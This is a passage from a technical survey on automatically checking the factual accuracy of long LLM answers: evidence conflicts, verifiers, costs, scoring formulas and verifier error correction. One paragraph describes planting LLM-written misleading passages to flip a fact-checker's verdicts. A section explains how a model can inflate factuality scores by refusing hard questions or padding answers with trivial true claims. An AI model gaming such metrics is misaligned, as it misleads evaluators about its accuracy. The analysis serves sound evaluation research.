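A wider search is more likely to return pages that contradict each other. VeriScore and FaStfact both count a claim as unsupported when the pages conflict, although FaStfact gives these claims a separate label. One wrong page can therefore cause a true claim to be counted as unsupported, even if several accurate pages support it.

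Counting how many pages are on each side is a poor solution, because pages copy from one another. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, try to weigh the evidence by quality. For each piece of evidence, a model decides whether it supports the claim, refutes it or is irrelevant. The model also gives it four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Directness:** whether it addresses the main point of the claim.
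- **Match:** whether it concerns the same person or thing, time, place and numbers.
- **Reliability:** whether the source seems trustworthy.
- **Information:** whether it contains facts, rather than a headline or a repeated rumour.

The quality of a piece of evidence is the average of its four scores. CoVer adds up the quality on each side and chooses the side with the larger total.

Adding up scores can still let several copies of an error outweigh a better source. Suppose the official list of Strand Medal winners gives Lund's year as 1988 and scores 0.95. Three blogs that copied one another give 1989. Each blog scores 1 for directness and match but only 0.2 for reliability and information, for an average of 0.60. Together they total 1.80, so CoVer would reject the correct year. CoVer does discard low-quality evidence, but only after choosing the side with the higher total.

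*GPE* (2026) describes a judge instructed to consider the sources' independence, reliability and dates, not just the number of pages. If the judge recognised the three blogs as copies, it could count them as one source, and the official list would outweigh them by 0.95 to 0.60.

#### How well CoVer handles conflicts

Zhang and colleagues tested CoVer on 33,686 posts from the social network X. Users had attached notes to each post, some calling it misleading and others defending it. The correct verdict came from other users' ratings of these notes. CoVer was 86.0% accurate, but 81.5% of the posts had the label "refuted", so a program that always answered "refuted" would have done nearly as well.

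Balanced accuracy was only 64.5%. If the test used the same mix of posts, the two figures imply that CoVer caught about 99% of the refuted posts but accepted only about 30% of the supported ones.

CoVer's rules help explain this imbalance. Ties and insufficient evidence both count as "refuted". CoVer rechecks only "supported" verdicts, and the second check can overturn them if, for instance, the evidence concerns another person or merely quotes a rumour. BAFE does the opposite and rechecks only rejections. CoVer's approach suits a platform trying to stop rumours, but it would be far too strict for scoring an answer that is mostly true.

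The posts are also an imperfect test of factual conflicts. In about a third of the disagreements examined, the largest group, users disagreed about whether the post needed a note at all. CoVer could also see the notes' helpfulness ratings, which had helped determine the correct verdicts.

### Choosing which sources to trust

A checker can try to keep unreliable pages out of its evidence. The system in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) looks up professional ratings of a publisher's credibility before extracting text from its pages. But a rating for a whole site is a rough guide, because a respected newspaper can get a year wrong, and a small local site may be the only one to mention a scientist's work on a film. A strict list of approved sites would reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections.

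*Attacks by Content* (2025) argues that automated systems should judge the reliability of sources as a separate step, as historians do, and gather evidence about the source as well as the claim. It also recommends deciding in advance what the system should do if it finds no evidence or conflicting evidence.

Finding reliable evidence is harder when someone has planted misleading pages. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) used a language model to write plausible passages designed to appear in search results and change the fact-checker's verdict. Some contained made-up support for false claims, and others contained misleading evidence against true ones.

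On a set of political claims with six possible labels, the damage grew as the checker retrieved more passages, because it retrieved more of the false ones. On another set, with three labels, the damage stayed low and didn't grow steadily. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference may be partly chance. Still, the first result is another reason not to assume that more evidence is safer.

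### Fixing the date

Even a reliable page can be out of date. FActScore uses a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, so it would count a later job change or award as unsupported. It would also accept an answer that was correct in 2023 but no longer is. Live search can find newer information, but its results are harder to reproduce.

*VeriFact* (2025) describes a benchmark that includes the full web pages retrieved as evidence, so later users can check answers against the same pages. However, these pages came from searches made to check particular answers, so they may not cover other true claims that a new model makes.

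A source also can't confirm events that happened after it was published. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2025) checked 11,943 claims by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the YouTube videos it had cited for them. The verifiers received each video's upload date and had a separate label for claims about events after that date.

Between 3.7% and 18.7% of the claims lacked support, depending on which of three models checked them. These claims typically added a specific detail that wasn't in the video or overstated what the video contained, and most didn't contradict it. An added detail may be true and appear in another source, so a checker that used the whole web might accept some of these claims.

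For a claim about something that can change, a checker should record the date the answer was written and look for evidence from around that time. The date doesn't matter for "Maria Lund won the Strand Medal in 1988", but "Maria Lund is the head of the institute" could be true one year and false the next.

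## Deciding whether the evidence supports the claim, and at what cost

After the search, the verifier compares each claim with the evidence and gives a verdict. This can take a lot of computation. As *MiniCheck* points out, a FActScore biography has 26 to 41 claims and each must be compared with five passages, so a verifier that reads one passage at a time makes 130 to 205 comparisons.

### Two labels or more

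Evidence can support a claim, contradict it, or do neither. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, define these three outcomes for sentences in reports written by deep research agents:

- **Supported:** sources back every factual part of the sentence, directly or by a valid inference, and no equally credible source contradicts any part.
- **Contradictory:** a reliable source contradicts at least one part, and nothing equally strong supports that part.
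- **Inconclusive:** nothing clearly contradicts the sentence, but at least one part lacks support, or the evidence on it conflicts.

These definitions take the credibility of sources into account, while simpler rules don't. MiniCheck, a small trained verifier, compares a claim *c* with each document *D*ⱼ separately and outputs 1 for support and 0 otherwise. The final verdict is the highest of these outputs:

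verdict(c) = maxⱼ M(Dⱼ, c)

Suppose the official list of winners gives 1988 as the year Maria Lund won the Strand Medal, and a blog gives 1989. MiniCheck's rule would accept either year, because one document supports each. VeriScore's rule would reject both, because one document contradicts each. Under Huang and colleagues' definitions, 1988 is supported and 1989 is contradictory, as long as the verifier recognises that the list is more reliable than the blog.

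#### What merging the labels hides

Like most builders of checkers, Huang and colleagues merge "contradictory" and "inconclusive" when they compute accuracy. The merged label makes it harder to interpret a score. Suppose an answer has *n* claims, of which the evidence supports *S* and neither supports nor contradicts *N*. If every verdict is right and the sources are accurate, the share of true claims lies in this range:

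S/n ≤ share of true claims ≤ (S + N)/n

Two answers that each have ten claims, seven of them supported, both have a factual precision of 0.70. If the evidence contradicts the remaining three claims in the first answer, exactly 70% of its claims are true. If the search found nothing on the remaining three in the second answer, anywhere from 70% to 100% of its claims could be true.

Leaving inconclusive claims out of the score would create a different problem. The original answer about Lund would score 4/4 instead of 4/5, because the encyclopaedia doesn't mention the film. A model could then improve its score by inventing obscure details, such as an award, that published sources are unlikely to contradict.

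Xie and colleagues avoid the middle label in another way. Their checker, FIRE, has to call every claim true or false. To test it on data with four labels, they counted "partially supported" claims as true and "refuted" claims as false, and removed those labelled "not supported". Their results therefore don't show how FIRE handles claims that annotators found no support for. Their treatment of partially supported claims also differs from that of Huang and colleagues, who would count a sentence with one unsupported part as unsupported.

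Reporting all three counts would solve most of these problems, but the verifier has to produce them. *VeriFastScore* describes a model trained with a single "unsupported" label for claims that the evidence either doesn't mention or contradicts. Its users can't separate the two kinds without judging the claims again.

### Prompting a general model

The simplest verifier is a general language model prompted with the claim and the evidence. It needs no special training, and it can explain its verdict.

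An expensive model isn't always worth the price. When Xie and colleagues ran FIRE on 631 claims, OpenAI's o1-preview cost $145.66 and GPT-4o-mini cost $0.19, not counting searches, but their F1 scores for identifying false claims were 0.69 and 0.67, respectively. These are 2024 models and prices. Many claims in such tests are common knowledge, so the difference in F1 could be larger on difficult claims.

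A general model can also be too literal. In one case, the model rejected a claim about the "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" because the name in the evidence was "Word-Cross Puzzle". Xie and colleagues reviewed 135 of FIRE's errors and attributed 26 to reasoning, including eight where the model was too strict. Telling the model to be less strict and more open-minded did not help, and F1 fell by 0.01 for both true and false claims.

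### Training a small verifier

MiniCheck is a much smaller model that only decides whether a document supports a claim. Its best version has 770 million parameters and is built on Flan-T5, an open Google model.

The difficulty is finding enough training examples, because people would have to label subtle errors by hand. The MiniCheck researchers had GPT-4 create them instead. One method starts from a claim, such as "Maria Lund won the Strand Medal in 1988", and works like this:

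1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For example, one might say that Lund won the medal in the year her institute opened, and the other that the institute opened in 1988.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes both sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document without one of the sentences, and then checks that the remaining information doesn't support the fact. This document doesn't support the claim.

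The two documents are so similar that the small model can't do well just by matching words. It has to learn to combine information from different sentences.

The other method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises part of a document in one sentence, and software then removes the original sentences one at a time. After each removal, GPT-4 judges which facts in the summary still have support. The two methods produced about 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from an existing dataset, choosing ones that earlier models had got wrong.

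On about 13,000 test claims from ten datasets, MiniCheck's average balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for the best earlier small checker. Running the whole test cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. The accuracy figures assume that the human labels are right.

The averages combine very different scores on individual datasets. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts, MiniCheck scored 59.0% and GPT-4 59.2%, not much better than guessing. On another dataset, they scored 86.2% and 87.8%. MiniCheck is therefore a cheap substitute for GPT-4, but both judged some kinds of claims poorly.

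MiniCheck also gives no reasons for its verdicts, and its training data are all in English. Because it judges one document at a time, it can't confirm a claim that depends on facts from two documents unless someone joins them first.

With a cheap verifier, searching for evidence can cost far more than checking claims against it. At MiniCheck's test price, comparing 23 claims with one document each would cost about $0.0004. The 23 Google searches that VeriScore would run for those claims cost about $0.017, or 40 times as much.

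### Searching again before deciding

MiniCheck has to judge whatever evidence it receives. An agent can look for more if the evidence seems inadequate. FIRE does this with a simple loop:

1. The model receives the claim, without any evidence at first.
2. If it is confident, it answers "true" or "false". Otherwise, it writes a search query.
3. Software runs the search and adds the results to the evidence.
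4. The model decides again whether to answer or search.
5. When it reaches a fixed limit on searches, it has to give a verdict.

Because models tend to repeat their queries, Xie and colleagues also tried stopping the loop when two consecutive queries or sets of results were very similar. This cut the search cost by about a third, from $0.44 to $0.29 for the 631 claims, without lowering performance.

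Requiring at least one search per claim nearly doubled the cost of searching but did not improve the results, and requiring two made them slightly worse. Xie and colleagues conclude that most of the claims were easy enough to judge without much searching, and that extra search results could add noise.

The prompt also affects how often the model searches. In one of the datasets, GPT-4o-mini judged most claims without searching when it could write out its reasoning, but searched at least once for most claims when the prompt told it not to write out its reasoning. Writing out the reasoning seems to make the model more confident, so the number of searches doesn't depend only on how difficult a claim is.

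Later evidence for this kind of loop is mixed. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compares a single search with an agent modelled on FIRE, using two small sets of claims:

| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 38.1% correct | 60.0% correct |
| Search again if unsure | 47.6% correct | 56.4% correct |
| Evidence supplied with the dataset | 87.3% correct | 70.9% correct |

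The agent got six more claims right than the single search on AVeriTeC and two fewer on ClimateCheck. These differences are too small to show that searching again generally helps. The agent also received up to eight passages in its second round, compared with three for the single search, so its gain on AVeriTeC may come partly from having more text. Using the supplied evidence gave a much larger gain, which suggests that finding the right passages matters more than deciding when to stop searching.

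#### DeepFact-Eval

Huang and colleagues built an agent, DeepFact-Eval, that checks deep research reports one sentence at a time. These reports are harder to check because a claim may depend on a detail halfway through a scientific paper, which a search snippet is unlikely to contain.

Suppose a report says that a 1988 study by Maria Lund found that ice ridges double the drag on ships (the study is invented, like Lund). DeepFact-Eval would check the sentence as follows:

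1. **Read the whole report.** The agent looks for context that the sentence needs. An earlier section might say that the study covered only the Baltic Sea.
2. **Plan broad queries.** It writes several different searches, perhaps for Lund's publications, the drag caused by ice ridges, and later studies of Baltic shipping.
3. **Find and summarise documents.** It runs the searches on Google, and a cheaper model summarises each document.
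4. **Ask detailed questions.** A summary might say that Lund measured drag but leave out the result. The agent therefore asks how much the ridges increased the drag, and finds the answer in the document.
5. **Repeat or answer.** If the evidence is insufficient and the budget allows, the agent returns to step 2. Otherwise, it gives a verdict and a reason based on the documents.

If the study reported a 40% increase, it would contradict the sentence. A checker that read only the summaries might have accepted the sentence, because the study, the author and the topic all match.

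In the published tests, the agent could run the loop at most twice, with up to five queries each time, and keep up to 40 sources. It used GPT-4.1 for most of the work and GPT-4.1 mini for the summaries. With the two unsupported labels merged, its verdicts were 83.4% accurate. The average cost was $1.16 per sentence, almost nine tenths of which was for text the models read and the rest for text they wrote.

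Accuracy also depended on the model. With GPT-5 it rose to 87.2%, and with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, it fell to 72.5%.

At $1.16 per sentence, checking a report with 200 factual sentences would cost $232. This may be reasonable for a report that will guide a medical or engineering decision, but not for routine use.

### What it costs to check one answer

*VeriFastScore* gives a detailed account of what VeriScore does with an average answer, which has 14 sentences and 23 claims:

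| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Model calls to extract claims | 14 |
| Google searches | 23 |
| Model calls to judge claims | 23 |
| **Total** | **60** |

This takes about 100 seconds, with 83 spent on the models and 21 on the searches, so faster models or fewer model calls would help much more than faster searches.

Zhao and colleagues measured three other checkers on biographies:

| Checker | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
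|---|---|---|
| FActScore | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| BAFE | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |
| SAFE | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |

SAFE's time is how long it takes when its steps run one after another. Running several at once would be faster but would cost the same, because it would use the same calls and searches. BAFE is cheaper mainly because it runs far fewer web searches. FActScore is cheapest because it runs no web searches, but it also agreed with human annotators least often.

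VeriScore's 100 seconds and SAFE's 28.7 minutes aren't directly comparable. The biographies that Zhao and colleagues gave to annotators had about 44 claims each, nearly twice as many as the average answer in the VeriScore test. If they timed SAFE on the same biographies, it took about 39 seconds per claim, compared with 4.5 for VeriScore. The hardware and models also differed, so the methods don't explain the whole gap.

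Costs in dollars are even harder to compare. In 2024, Song and colleagues estimated that the fixed instructions for SAFE's revision and relevance-check steps cost $1.70 per 100 claims. Zhao and colleagues' figure for the whole procedure works out to about $1.13 per 100 claims, again assuming 44 claims per biography. When Xie and colleagues ran SAFE on already extracted claims, it cost $1.66 per 100 claims with GPT-4o and $0.60 with GPT-4o-mini. Prices depend on the model and the year, so counts of calls, searches and tokens are more useful for planning.

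### Checking the whole answer in one pass

VeriFastScore replaces VeriScore's 37 model calls with one. It runs one search per sentence, then a trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters reads the answer and all the search snippets, lists the claims and labels each one.

The researchers trained it on the claims and verdicts that VeriScore produced for thousands of answers. GPT-4o could not do the same job from a prompt with three examples. It extracted no claims from about 29% of the answers, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with VeriScore's.

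The trained model reduced the average time for extracting and judging claims from 83 seconds to 9.5, and for searches from 21.4 seconds to 13.5. The paper reports an overall speedup of 6.6 times, but these averages give a speedup of about 4.5 times. The higher figure may be an average of the speedups for individual answers.

The savings come with several drawbacks. One is that the searches run before pronouns are replaced with names, so one of the queries about Lund would be "She later advised on the film Cold Water". Results for the other sentences may make up for this, because the model sees all the evidence together.

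The claims and verdicts also don't always match VeriScore's. With evidence from sentence searches, the fast model reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same label, gave another 18% a different label, and missed 15%. Its scores for individual answers still had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's, partly because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out.

VeriScore makes mistakes too, so the model isn't always wrong when it disagrees with VeriScore. One of the researchers therefore checked 401 claims from 21 answers by hand. The model's labels were wrong for 8.5% of the claims, and about three quarters of these errors were false acceptances. The model left out claims in about 29% of the answers. In half of those answers, it extracted claims only from the last few sentences, so earlier mistakes would have gone unnoticed.

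The researchers also tried to train a model to output a score without listing claims. It was 75% accurate on its training data but only 45% on new answers, and they abandoned it.

One-pass checking makes sense for comparing large numbers of answers, where some of its errors will average out, but it is less suitable for finding every mistake in a particular answer.

### Skipping the search when the model is confident

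FaStfact, by Wan and colleagues, searches only for claims that the model isn't already confident about. It also extracts claims from larger chunks of the answer instead of single sentences. Wan and colleagues report that these two changes greatly reduce time and token use while keeping the checker reliable.

FIRE can skip searches in the same way, and its results give a better idea of the trade-off. Xie and colleagues ran FIRE and SAFE on 559 claims, using GPT-4o-mini for both:

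| | SAFE | FIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost | $0.43 | $0.14 |
| Search cost | $2.93 | $0.20 |
| Time | 4.25 hours | 1.25 hours |

FIRE's total cost was about a tenth of SAFE's. Its model costs were about a third of SAFE's, and its search costs were about a fifteenth. Xie and colleagues report that FIRE reduced model costs by an average factor of 7.6 and search costs by an average factor of 16.5, but these averages also include comparisons with other checkers.

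On two of the three datasets, FIRE caught about as many false claims as SAFE. On FacTool-QA, which seems to contain rarer facts, SAFE caught 79% of the 56 false claims and FIRE caught 59%, a difference of about 11 claims. With the larger GPT-4o, the gap was smaller (77% for SAFE and 71% for FIRE).

Skipping the search is riskiest when the verifier shares the misconceptions of the model that wrote the answer, because a confident verifier then never sees the evidence that could correct it. Xie and colleagues attributed 16 of FIRE's 135 errors to false information that the verifying model had learned in training.

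A checker can miss a large share of the false claims and still give an overall score close to the correct one. Suppose an answer has 95 true claims and 5 false ones, and the checker accepts all the true claims but catches only 3 of the false ones. It would give a score of 97% instead of 95%, but a reader relying on it to find mistakes would miss 2 of the 5.

A model may also be confident about something that has since changed. It makes sense to require a search for claims about current jobs, recent events and little-known people, and skip it only for stable common knowledge.

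### Judging related claims together

Sentences in the same report often need the same sources. A cheaper version of DeepFact-Eval therefore groups sentences with related content, searches for evidence on the whole group, and judges the sentences together:

| Sentences per group | Cost per sentence | Accuracy | Share of accepted sentences that were really supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.16 | 83.4% | 85.7% |
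| 5 | $0.30 | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| 10 | $0.21 | 76.3% | 76.4% |

Groups of ten cut the cost by 82% but raised the error rate from 16.6% to 23.7%. That is about 40% more mistakes, though Huang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minor. Most of the savings and added errors came from moving to groups of five.

Almost all the extra mistakes were unsupported sentences that the agent accepted. It accepted 88% of the supported sentences when it judged them separately and 89% in groups of ten. But the share of unsupported sentences it accepted, inferred from the published figures, rose from about 25% to about 44%. This may be because the agent asks fewer detailed questions about each sentence when it checks ten at once, and accepts a sentence when the evidence only covers the same topic.

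This makes the grouped version a poor first filter. If it checked a whole report and the full version rechecked only the rejected sentences, nearly half of the unsupported sentences would never be rechecked. A user who can't afford to check every sentence at $1.16 could instead run the full version on the sentences that the report's main conclusions depend on and the grouped version on the rest.

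## Turning verdicts into a score

After the verifier judges every claim, the checker combines the verdicts into one score. Factual precision ignores what an answer leaves out, so Wei and colleagues, who built SAFE, combined it with a recall term based on a target number of claims, *K*. Song and colleagues use the same measure, called F1@K, in VeriScore.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

Let *T* be the number of claims extracted from an answer and *S* the number that the evidence supports. Then:

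- Precision: P = S/T
- Recall: R = min(1, S/K)
- F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S = 0

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. An answer reaches full recall once it has *K* supported claims, whatever those claims are about.

The choice of *K* can decide which of two answers is better:

| | Supported claims | Precision | F1@K with K = 10 | F1@K with K = 50 |
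|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Answer B | 35 of 50 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

With *K* = 10, both answers have full recall, so A scores higher because its precision is higher. With *K* = 50, A's recall is only 16/50, or 0.32, and B scores much higher. A still scores higher at *K* = 18, but B does from *K* = 19.

For an answer with fewer than *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to:

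F1@K = 2S/(T + K)

Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance that the evidence supports it is more than half the current score. With *K* = 50, answer A scores 0.457, so even a guess with a 25% chance of being supported raises its expected score. Ten extra claims, only three of them supported, would raise A's score to 0.475 while lowering its precision from 0.80 to 0.63. Once an answer has *K* supported claims, guessing no longer raises the expected score, because recall can't rise any further.

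### Choosing K

For each type of prompt, Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims extracted from the answers of all the models they tested. *K* was 26 for biographies, 32 for the factual prompts written for SAFE, and 11 for ordinary conversations with ChatGPT.

Under this rule, an answer with the median number of claims has an F1@K equal to its precision. Longer answers score above their precision (unless none of their claims are supported), and shorter ones score below it. The target, *K*, also depends on which models are compared. Adding a few wordy models would raise *K* and lower the scores of many answers that hadn't changed, so F1@K scores with different values of *K* aren't comparable.

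Song and colleagues warn that the measure favours long answers, even when the user needs only a short one. In their test, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged 8.6 sentences per answer and had an average score of 43.5, while another averaged 16.0 sentences and 56.0. They attribute the first version's low score to its shorter answers. A model's rank can therefore depend on *K* and on how many irrelevant claims it makes.

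Later papers define the target *K* differently or drop it. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, describe *K* as the expected number of correct claims, which is lower than the number of claims extracted. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls *K* a "semi-arbitrary constant" and instead reports the number of supported claims and a separate rating of how helpful the answer is.

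*Beyond Precision* measures recall against a list of reference facts, which can differ in importance. This is much closer to what recall should mean, because an answer can't make up for a missing key fact by adding minor ones, but every question needs its own list.

### How to get high precision without a good answer

A model can raise its precision by writing less, by refusing difficult questions, or by adding claims that are almost certainly true.

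Answers with similar precision can differ greatly in how many claims they contain. With ChatGPT as the verifier, GPT-4's biographies had a FActScore of 73.1 and ChatGPT's had 71.6. Min and colleagues report that GPT-4 answered 88% of the prompts, with 61 claims per answer, while ChatGPT answered 84%, with 37 claims per answer. Multiplying each model's score by its response rate and claims per answer gives roughly 39 supported claims per prompt for GPT-4 and 22 for ChatGPT.

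Refusals don't lower a model's FActScore, because the score averages over only the prompts the model answered. In the human-checked data, ChatGPT refused 14% of the prompts and InstructGPT less than 1%. Counting each refusal as zero would lower ChatGPT's score from 58.3 to 50.0 and InstructGPT's only from 42.5 to 42.3, halving the gap between them. Refusing helps a model's score most when the prompts are about obscure people, since ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known.

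F1@K goes to the other extreme by scoring a refusal 0, the same as an answer in which everything is false, because neither contains any supported claims. When Luo and colleagues tested a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B trained to abstain when unsure, its average score on five benchmarks was 30.2, compared with 65.6 for the original. Some of those refusals may have been better for the user than a confident false answer. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the precision, which avoids having to decide how to score a refusal.

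Adding trivial claims to an answer can raise both measures. The original answer about Maria Lund had four supported claims out of five. Adding five safe ones, such as "Oslo is a city" and "Sea ice is frozen water", would raise its precision from 0.80 to 0.90. With *K* = 10, its F1@K would rise even more, from 0.53 to 0.90, because the added claims also increase recall.

### Why longer answers are less precise

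Min and colleagues found that the later parts of a biography contained more errors than the earlier parts for all three models they studied. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length directly by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changing only the requested length, from about 100 to about 500 words. They scored the results with their checker, BAFE.

Precision, the share of claims that were supported, fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

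Zhao and colleagues considered three explanations and tested each one on biographies.

Early errors do not seem to be the main cause of later ones, since that would produce long runs of mistakes. An unsupported claim did make the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the effect disappeared after that. In another test, GPT-4o continued from a first sentence with errors put into it, such as a changed date of birth for Harrison Ford. The precision of the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but that of the rest hardly changed (90.8% with the original sentence, 91.2% with the altered one). However, a wrong date of birth affects little else in a biography, so a wrong profession would have been a harder test.

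GPT-4o wrote a section of 100 to 500 words on a person's early or personal life, followed by a 200-word section on their career. The precision of the career section stayed between about 92.3% and 92.8% however long the first section was, so in this test there was no clear sign that the model loses accuracy as the text before it grows.

**The model runs out of facts it knows well.** This test compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words split between two topics. Both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts overall. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher when the model could change topic. For early life and personal life, for example, it was 85.4% with two topics and 82.5% with one.

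The third explanation fits the results best, although Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not directly observe what the model knows. One of their examples fits it less well. A 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly says that he became a chief justice in 2009, but the 100-word version had given the start of his term as February 2010. The model could produce a better date, so this mistake doesn't seem to come from a shortage of facts.

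The experiment covers only one model and one checker. In a separate test, BAFE disagreed with human annotators on about 11% of claims, well above the four-point fall in precision. Longer biographies also contain more obscure details, for which evidence is harder to find, so some of the fall could come from the checker wrongly rejecting true claims.

### How verifier errors change the score

A checker can make many mistakes and still give the right score, because wrongly accepted claims cancel out wrongly rejected ones. Let *p* be the true precision, *s* the share of true claims that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of false claims that it accepts. On average:

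observed precision = ps + (1 − p)f

Suppose an answer has 100 claims, 60 of them true, and the verifier accepts true claims at a rate of *s* = 0.9 and false claims at a rate of *f* = 0.15. It accepts 54 of the 60 true claims and 6 of the 40 false ones, which gives a score of 0.60. This score is correct, although 12 of the 100 verdicts are wrong.

This happens at only one level of precision. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the break-even point for any imperfect automatic judge. In the notation used here, it is f/(1 − s + f), which for this verifier is 0.15/0.25 = 0.60. Less accurate answers get scores that are too high, and more accurate answers get scores that are too low:

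| True precision | Observed precision | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.375 | +0.075 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.863 | −0.088 |

Measured differences between models also shrink, because the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by *s* − *f*. With this verifier, a ten-point lead would appear as 7.5 points. A checker tested on 2023 models whose precision was near 60% could therefore give a very inaccurate score to a newer model whose claims are nearly all true.

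If *s* and *f* are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true precision:

p = (observed precision − f)/(s − f)

For the last row of the table, this gives (0.8625 − 0.15)/0.75 = 0.95. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

In practice, someone has to estimate *s* and *f* by comparing the verifier's verdicts with human labels, and errors in those estimates carry over to the corrected score. Labelling 100 true and 100 false claims would leave a margin of error of roughly eight points on the corrected 0.95, by Lee and colleagues' formula, which is about as large as the error that the correction removes. Labelling 1,000 true claims would reduce the margin to between two and three points, but labelling more false ones would barely help because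 so few of the answer's claims are false. Even these margins are optimistic, since they rest on the assumption that the verifier's mistakes on different claims are independent.

### What FActScore's 2% error rate means

Min and colleagues reported in 2023 that their automatic score had an error rate below 2%. This is easy to misread as meaning that 98% of the verdicts were right. Their error rate is the difference between a model's automatic score and its human score, averaged over all its biographies. The table shows the difference for several of their setups, with a plus sign where the automatic score was too high:

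| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| LLaMA with retrieval and the masked-token test | −1.4 | +0.4 | −9.9 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.8 |
| LLaMA with retrieval only | +14.1 | +17.1 | +0.1 |
| Random verdicts | +7.5 | −8.3 | −21.5 |

No single setup stayed below 2 points for all three models. Doing so would require using LLaMA with the masked-token test for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and another verifier for PerplexityAI. Choosing the right verifier for each model required the human scores, which nobody has for a new model. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the best setup depends on the model, and they advise running both of their main ones.

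Random verdicts gave InstructGPT a score of 50, which was closer to the human score of 42.5 than the score from LLaMA with retrieval. An accurate average is therefore weak evidence that a checker can judge individual claims.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how many verdicts were wrong. If people mark a share *g* of the claims as unsupported and the verifier marks a share *h*, the share of wrong verdicts is (g + h)(1 − F1), where F1 measures how well the verifier spots unsupported claims. For LLaMA with the masked-token test on ChatGPT's biographies, this is (0.417 + 0.413) × (1 − 0.705), or about 24%. For ChatGPT as the verifier, it is about 15%. LLaMA still came within 0.4 points of the human score, while ChatGPT missed it by 6.8 because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims.

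Both setups ranked the three models correctly, but the true gaps were large. PerplexityAI led ChatGPT by 13.2 points in the human scores but by only 2.9 with the LLaMA setup, so a smaller true lead could have disappeared.

#### Error rates differ between models

The correction formula can't simply repair these scores. If a verifier had the same *s* and *f* for every model, its error would fall steadily as true precision rose. In both main setups, the error instead rises from InstructGPT to ChatGPT and then falls for PerplexityAI, so the verifiers' error rates must have varied with the model that wrote the text. This may be because PerplexityAI copied so much irrelevant material from its search results.

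Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used language models to grade other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one grader had an *s* − *f* of 0.38 for answers by a Qwen model but only 0.09 for answers by Google's Gemma 3. Applying one correction to both models can make the less accurate one appear clearly better, so Fiedler recommends estimating *s* − *f* separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison. Grading exam answers differs from checking claims against evidence, but the correction uses the same arithmetic in both cases.

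The error also depends on the subject. When Min and colleagues tried FActScore on ten ChatGPT summaries of research papers about language technology, the automatic score was 73.6, which was 7.4 points higher than the 66.2 from the researchers' own labels. Ten summaries are too few to estimate the error precisely, but they give no reason to expect the 2% error for biographies to hold for other subjects.

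### Weighting claims by potential harm

Every formula so far counts a wrong drug dose the same as a wrong publication date. Wanner and colleagues instead weight claims by their importance to the question. VetScore, the veterinary checker by Kartáč and colleagues, weights them by the harm that could result if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it. A language model rates this harm from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient), regardless of whether the claim is true.

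If claim *i* has a harm rating *w*ᵢ, and *v*ᵢ is 1 when the cited excerpts support it and 0 otherwise, the score is:

score = 1 − Σ wᵢ^2.426 (1 − vᵢ) / Σ wᵢ^2.426

Kartáč and colleagues set the exponent to 2.426 so that claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight in a text with equal numbers of claims at each of the five levels.

Suppose an answer about treating a dog makes four claims: the dose (rated 5), the time between doses (4), a common symptom (2) and the year of a study (1). Their weights are 49.6, 28.9, 5.4 and 1. The score is 0.99 if only the year lacks support and 0.42 if only the dose does. Plain precision would be 0.75 in both cases.

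VetScore also has an absolute version, which adds up the weights of the unsupported claims without dividing by the total. This sum has no upper limit and measures how much risky material went unconfirmed.

Veterinary students and practitioners rated 4,986 claims for support and for harm. They agreed less about harm (0.46, on a scale similar to kappa) than about support (0.62). The table compares VetScore with a version that leaves out the harm ratings, using Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge. The figures are rank correlations with scores calculated from the experts' ratings:

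| Type of score | With harm ratings | Without harm ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the weight supported, per passage | 0.760 | 0.770 |
| Absolute weight unsupported, per passage | 0.740 | 0.666 |

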